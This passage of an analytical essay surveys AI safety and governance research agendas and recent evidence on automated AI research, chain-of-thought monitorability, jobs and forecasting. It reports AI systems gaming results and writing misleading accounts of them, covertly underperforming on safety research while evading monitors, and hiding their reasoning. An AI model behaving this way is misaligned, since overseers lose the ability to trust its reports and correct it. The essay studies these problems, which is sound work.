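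OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after a correction, mainly for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote misleading accounts of their results. Two newer models that had probably learned the human method from their training data still failed to match it, which suggests that coming up with ideas is not the only difficulty.

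Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. METR's own tests also showed a weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

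These failures are compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic, where people still choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 60 days of that work ten times as fast but does not help with the rest. The project now takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, so research is more than twice as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. Research can speed up beyond that only if AI gets better at the remaining work, much of which may be the judgement that both Owen and Bye, and Kirgis and colleagues, found lacking.

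#### Will the acceleration continue?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks Dafoe's question into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An invented example shows how much the middle step matters. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI adds 15% to research labour. If there are too few chips for experiments, total research effort might rise by only half as much as labour, or 7.5%. If each extra 1% of effort improves AI by 1.2%, the next improvement is 9%. Each improvement is smaller than the last, and the process fades. If effort instead rises by 60% as much as labour, the next improvement is 10.8%, and the process accelerates.

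METR's report made Davidson much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the second. He argues that a doubling without a shortage of chips rules out the most pessimistic views, but that a shortage could still appear later. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. This reading is sensible because a strong effect of AI on research in one year does not show that the effect will keep growing.

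### How costly is safety, and are tests enough?

Nobody can yet place advanced AI on Dafoe's scale of safety costs. Adding up what companies spend on safety would not help much, because nobody knows whether that is enough to prevent a catastrophe. The model that OpenAI scrapped in 2026 suggests the cost can sometimes be high, since discarding a finished system wastes much of the money spent developing it.

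There is now better evidence on whether testing is enough. When Dafoe warned in 2018 that a system might manipulate its overseers, he was mainly arguing about future machines. Since then, the main practical safeguard has been for people or other models to check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer for signs of trouble.

This safeguard is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Monitors that see only a model's actions missed more misbehaviour in tests of recent models, and the institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

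The trend may be hard to stop. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If so, developers who make models more capable in the usual way will also make them harder to monitor. Reading a model's reasoning is fairly cheap, and any replacement will probably cost more, so safety could become more expensive as AI improves.

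OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

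This supports Dafoe's warning, although the model may not have been strategically deceiving anyone. A test shows what a system can do only if the system does its best. If the graded items fairly measure useful work, the result also implies that a developer would need about 1.6 times as much AI labour to do the same amount of work on safety as on capabilities. Safety research would then fall behind even if a company divided its computing power equally between the two.

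In the 2016 survey, most researchers gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. These answers show that concern is common among experts, but they don't measure how hard it is to make AI safe. The results on monitoring are more informative and make it less plausible that safety is easy.

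### Jobs and public opinion

Dafoe worried that AI and related trends could displace enough workers to cause a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. He quoted the economist Lawrence Summers, who suspected in 2017 that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by mid-century. Summers stressed that this trend had begun before self-driving vehicles replaced any drivers.

So far, the weakness has appeared in office jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

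They are right to say only "possible". The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumed trend. If there were 70 million such jobs at the start, expecting growth of 1% a year instead of 0.7% would by itself create a gap of about 1.3 million after six years. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced many people with AI. High interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic are other plausible explanations. A stronger case that AI is responsible would need to show that hiring fell most in the jobs where AI is most useful, even among companies facing similar business conditions.

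AI still fails at much ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the standards a human employee would have to meet. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been unacceptable. In one case, a model gave the systems it was testing too little room to answer, which caused 22% of the runs to fail. It then presented these failures as a finding about the systems.

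These results make mass replacement of office workers an unlikely explanation for the missing jobs, but they fit slower hiring quite well. If AI does a tenth of the work of ten people, a company may not replace the next one who leaves, even though AI could not do that person's whole job. The effect could grow suddenly, because AI saves little time on a task until its work no longer needs constant correction. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their test because a model could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

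Public opinion of AI was fairly favourable when Dafoe published his agenda. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. But 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management. The public also expected rapid progress. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, though this milestone is easier to reach than the one in the survey of experts.

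Americans have become more worried since then. The Pew Research Center found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Polls about general concern can't show whether a "Sputnik moment" for AI is coming, because people may worry about AI for years without it affecting how they vote.

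### What would make a good forecast?

In an appendix, Dafoe gives six rules for choosing events to forecast. The table applies them to METR's time horizon, perhaps the best-known measure of AI progress.

| A good target is | Meaning | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | It signals an important economic, security or technical achievement | Good, since software work is a large part of AI research |
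| Accurate | AI reaches it when the important event is near, and not otherwise | Doubtful, because models are weaker at tasks that need judgement |
| Well specified | Nobody can later dispute whether AI has reached it | Mixed, since many of the human times are estimates |
| Uncertain in the near term | The chance of reaching it soon is not close to 0 or 100% | Good until models can do nearly all the tasks |
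| Useful for longer forecasts | People who forecast it well also forecast distant events well | Unknown |
| Informative alongside others | It adds something that other targets do not | Limited, because many other tests also cover programming |

Accuracy is probably the most important weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is close to automating AI research, and that models would pass a certain test 95% of the time if it were. If models would also pass half the time when automation was still far off, a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 32%. If they would pass just 5% of the time when it was far off, a pass raises the probability to 83%. A test that developers can train for directly is more like the first case, and Dafoe warned against targets that people can reach without the important event being near.

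Other benchmarks break more basic rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Epoch AI's staff, in their latest benchmark reviews, had verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Success at that level was a good forecasting target in the spring, but people would learn little from forecasting it now.

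Epoch AI's research test comes closer to what Dafoe wanted. One could forecast whether, by the end of 2027, a model working alone will achieve at least half the gain of a human training method it has never seen. This question is relevant, and its answer is uncertain. To make it well specified, Epoch AI would have to decide in advance how to treat methods that slow down training, since that choice greatly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It would also need a new human method for each generation of models, because later models will probably have read about the old one.

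## How did later research agendas choose their priorities?

Later agendas chose their priorities mainly through the authors' own judgement, literature reviews, agreement at conferences, expert surveys, and scenarios of the future. Governments have also published agendas, which depend partly on what a public body is well placed to do. The method affects what gets left out. A survey can miss a topic because few people who know about it reply, and conference participants tend to avoid topics that would divide them.

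### The authors' own judgement

Bostrom, Russell and colleagues, and Dafoe relied mainly on their own judgement to choose priorities. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) did the same in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They looked for problems that researchers could already study by experiment in advanced systems, and found five, which they illustrated with an office-cleaning robot.

Some of the problems come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase in its way, which is a harmful side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, which is reward hacking. In other cases the designer knows the right objective but can't check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object. Finally, the robot could learn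 badly. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens, or clean a factory floor as if it were an office.

The problems of side effects and reward hacking develop the 2015 agenda's question of validity, and the factory example resembles Russell and colleagues' worry about concepts that fail in new situations. Amodei and colleagues left out formal proof almost entirely because they thought it was often not feasible for modern machine learning. They supported work on privacy, security and economics but left it to others. They also avoided arguing from superintelligence because they thought such extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the programme that followed the 2015 conference, so the earlier agenda had some influence even on this more cautious list.

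*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems in the original 2016 paper with real cases and looked for what the original categories missed. Those categories sort accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so they miss, for example, the commercial pressure behind Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought this caution had gone too far. They wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of explicitly discussed existential risk at length, though they were familiar with both the 2015 article and the 2016 list. Dafoe had written openly about extinction, but his agenda was not technical. One reason they gave was that work relevant to human survival usually helps with smaller problems too, so researchers explain their work in terms of those problems.

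Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions that could help humanity survive, deliberately chosen from very different parts of AI research. They kept Russell and colleagues' interest in learning people's preferences and in shutting systems down, but only 12 of the directions involve one person using one system. The other 17 involve several people, several systems or both, such as how a group could share control of a system while it runs. By including these, Critch and Krueger brought Dafoe's concern with many interacting actors into computer science.

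They discuss how each direction could do harm, but do not rank them. They remark that excluding everything with possible bad side effects would have left them with almost nothing. Bostrom had raised the same difficulty when he warned that some work on control would also make AI more capable.

### Mapping the literature

A literature review such as *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) depends less on what one or two people find important. Maas includes any work that helps answer part of the question of how to govern advanced AI, including studies of today's systems and of other technologies. He sorts it into work on what the problem is, who could do something about it, and what they should do.

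The first part continues Dafoe's study of the technical landscape and adds questions about who is likely to build advanced AI and what could hinder regulation. Some of the answers could be crucial considerations in Bostrom's sense, because they determine which policies would help. Most of the newer material is in the other two parts, which cover the chip supply chain, licences for developers, and temporary or permanent pauses.

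A review shows where researchers have written most, which may not be where more work would help most. Maas found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He marked some gaps by listing issues without any sources. He estimated that he had covered at best about 70% of the research on many questions, partly because much of it was unpublished.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, organised their questions in a grid. One axis lists what people who govern AI need to be able to do, such as assess a system, get access to it, verify claims about it and keep it secure. The other lists what they might do this to: data, computing power, models and deployed products. The cell for verification and computing power, for example, covers how an outsider could confirm where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing.

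Dafoe argued that countries are more likely to cooperate if they can verify compliance easily. Reuel and colleagues turn political needs like this into engineering problems. They leave inequality, jobs and the balance of power to agendas like his, and exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer. They also warn that tools for monitoring chips could be used to spy on people who own chips for legitimate reasons.

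A grid helpfully draws attention to combinations that few people have studied. But it gives every box the same space, even though being able to verify a treaty on training could matter far more than, say, a better catalogue of datasets.

### Agreement in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes. A planning committee of eight, including Russell and Tegmark, drafted the text from existing agendas and the *International AI Safety Report*. The participants then commented on it over several rounds.

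The Singapore Consensus (2025) divided the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The second and third areas closely resemble the technical part of the 2015 article. The glossary even repeats the article's two questions about building the system right and building the right system. But the second question, which defined "validity" in 2015, now defines "validation", and "validity" means how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. The new meaning fits a change in emphasis. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote mainly about designing systems, but by 2025 developers were using tests to decide whether to release systems, and people needed to know whether those tests were good.

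The participants excluded policy research, although they called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. Jobs and privacy, which had been part of the 2015 agenda, remained mainly as effects to measure.

They also pointed to research that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety. Rivals who meet at a conference can readily find such topics, but they are less likely to raise questions that would embarrass some of them, such as whether anyone should be building these systems at all.

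A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The biggest change was that societal resilience, which had been a subsection under control in 2025, became a fourth area after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

The 2026 text also gives more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Since users can remove many of the safeguards, the participants wanted ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of these models before release and better defences to protect others after release.

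Another priority is testing models that can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6 but did not consider the results reliable evidence of alignment, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. The recommendations in a companion report on AI agents include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it, which is a practical version of corrigibility.

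The participants concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This is probably the document's most important admission, because how to create those incentives is a policy question and so outside its scope.

### A survey of experts

None of these agendas ranks its priorities numerically. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked technical research topics this way in *Expert Survey*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They listed 105 topics in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about, but only 53 did.

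Respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. They did not measure neglectedness separately, but the second statement partly covers it, since extra money usually achieves more in a field with little funding.

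The table gives the top and bottom of the ranking and some topics in between, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
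| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Tests and monitoring ranked high, and theory ranked low. Formal verification, which Russell and colleagues had listed first among their technical headings, was far down the list. Respondents disagreed most about the related topic of building verifiable and robust AI architectures.

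The exact order of the topics means little. If one of the three people who rated the top topic's importance had answered 3 instead of 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. Multiplying the answers also gives odd results at the extremes, since a topic that everyone considered easy but useless for preventing harm would score 5 × 1 = 5, slightly more than the topic that came last. The sixth-placed topic is a safer choice than the first, because 16 people rated it and they largely agreed.

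The ranking's most serious weakness is that it omits 29 topics because too few people rated them. These include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, along with ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Most respondents worked in machine learning or computer science and chose other categories. A funder who reads only the ranking could easily take the missing answers as a sign that these topics are unimportant.

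Another survey, which asked about risks rather than research topics, shows how much the question and the people asked can matter. MIT Sloan describes the survey, a Delphi study in which experts give their judgements over several rounds to clarify where they agree. The experts identified the five risks most likely to produce the most severe harms over the next five years: competitive pressures, concentrated power, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. Dafoe had emphasised the first two, which are political dangers.

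### Working from scenarios

Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) as members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, and they speak only for that team. They start with four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and ask what people would need to know in each. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. In the second, the United States government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. In the third, governments leave companies mostly alone. In the fourth, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

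Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each scenario as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

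Three of the four dangers are also on Dafoe's list of catastrophes. The fourth is misuse, which replaces Dafoe's erosion of values through competition. Racing is still included, but as something that makes the other dangers worse.

Like Bostrom's test of robustness, this method can identify questions that are useful to answer whatever happens. For instance, how much computing power the leading AI systems will need matters in all four scenarios, because it determines whether controlling chips could enforce a halt and how easily a country could hide a project from saboteurs. The detailed design of an off switch matters in fewer scenarios.

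The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and they depend heavily on the belief that aligning superintelligence may take decades. A reader who expected alignment to be easier would rate loss of control lower in the second and third scenarios, and would have less reason to concentrate on a halt. The agenda is also long, with about 400 questions. Roughly 160 of them are marked as especially important, so a newcomer would still have to choose among those.

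*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers in depth a scenario in which AI produces a century of technological progress within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI's research effort matches that of humans, it would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by about 4%. A year after the two were equal, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People and institutions would have to make decisions in such a crisis without being able to think ten times as fast.

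MacAskill and Moorhouse look for problems that people can't leave to later AI systems, either because the problems arrive before aligned superintelligence does or because a solution, such as an agreement to share power, is possible only beforehand. They apply Bostrom's idea of questions with a deadline to politics and ethics as well as to the control problem. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems.

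MacAskill and Moorhouse's list includes two of Dafoe's concerns, the concentration of power and the erosion of values. They add the ownership of resources in space and emphasize the moral status of AI systems. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had already discussed digital minds in their chapter on public policy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more detailed questions, such as whether AI systems should be able to earn wages or choose to be switched off. Companies may train some systems to seem to have feelings and others to deny having any, so a system's statements about its feelings would be poor evidence either way.

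These questions might never come up if progress is slower than they expect, but rules against seizing power with an automated army would be worth having even if that century's worth of progress took fifty years.

### What a government chooses

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It renamed the institute in February 2025 to stress security, and the institute published its research agenda on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

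The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives three criteria. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government-backed organisation can best provide. The third criterion resembles Dafoe's advice to consider comparative advantage. An institute with access to unreleased models and to the intelligence services can study things that a university can't.

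The result is six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on people. The work on autonomous systems is closest to Bostrom and to Russell and colleagues, because it deals with AI that escapes human control. Most of the methods are new. For example, the institute built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills, and 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet.

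None of the six areas covers governments using AI to stay in power, the first catastrophe Dafoe lists. Governments are poorly placed to investigate themselves, so others will probably have to do this research. The AI Security Institute also keeps part of its agenda secret because the work is sensitive. That is reasonable for research on weapons, but it prevents outsiders from fully judging the institute's priorities.

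The AI Security Institute sorted the questions for its Alignment Project by academic discipline, so that a mathematician or an economist can easily find the ones they could work on. It warns that a longer entry does not mean a more important question. In the United States, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) announced a meeting for April 2026 with the narrower aim of identifying research priorities for securing AI systems against attack.

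### What was kept, added and dropped

The table follows the main topics from the three original agendas into the later ones.

| Topic | From 2014 to 2018 | In the later agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting and stopping AI systems | Bostrom's control problem, Russell and colleagues' corrigibility | Kept, with more on monitoring and interruption |
| Formal proof | Prominent in 2015 | Much less prominent |
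| Races and verifying agreements | Central for Dafoe | Kept, with more technical detail |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A minor topic | Often the first priority |
| Computing power | Mainly a way to forecast progress | Also something to monitor and restrict |
| Models that anyone can download | Dafoe's doubts about openness | A separate priority |
| Moral status of AI | Mostly in the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | A major topic for MacAskill and Moorhouse |
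| Jobs and inequality | Prominent in 2015 and 2018 | Mostly something to measure |
| Ideal governance | One of Dafoe's three clusters | Largely dropped, except by MacAskill and Moorhouse |

Most of the topics that later agendas added became possible to study, or urgent, only because the technology changed. In 2015, for example, there was no general-purpose model to test for help with biological weapons. Technological change is a weaker explanation for the topics they dropped, because AI's effect on jobs has become more pressing since 2018. Specialisation is a likelier reason. Technical researchers wrote most of the later agendas and left jobs and institutions to economists and political scientists, who may well be studying them under other names. The risk is that each group assumes another is doing the work.

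### Has any method picked better questions?

None of these agendas tests its method of choosing priorities against another, and there does not seem to be good evidence that one method is better. Many of them put testing near the top, but this agreement is weaker support for testing than it looks, because some of the agendas share sources. O'Brien and colleagues based their list of topics partly on the work of Reuel and colleagues and on another review, and the planning committee in Singapore drew on the same two sources.

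Later events give too little evidence to choose between the survey and the scenarios. They favour the scenarios on automated AI research, which Barnett and Scher, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, both treated as central at about the time of the survey. The survey included a topic on testing whether AI can automate AI research, but too few people rated it for it to be ranked. METR's findings at Anthropic have since shown how much the topic matters. The survey did well on two other topics. It ranked the monitoring of AI agents fourth and tests of cyber skills fifth, and both look like excellent choices after a year of AI-assisted attacks.

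There has been more time to evaluate the 2016 list. Reward hacking was a good choice, judging by the models that gamed Epoch AI's research test. But listing a problem can also make it look important, because researchers then study it, find examples and write papers, while an equally important problem that nobody listed stays obscure. Amodei and colleagues were also unusually well placed to promote their choices, since Amodei went on to run one of the leading AI companies.

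In a fairer test, separate groups would draw up lists at the same time, each using a different method, and a funder would support projects chosen at random from every list. Five years later, reviewers who did not know which list a project came from could judge the results. Fifty projects at $200,000 each would cost $10 million, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its 2025 call for proposals. The reviewers would still have to decide which results had mattered, and five years may be too soon to tell for research meant to prevent a catastrophe.
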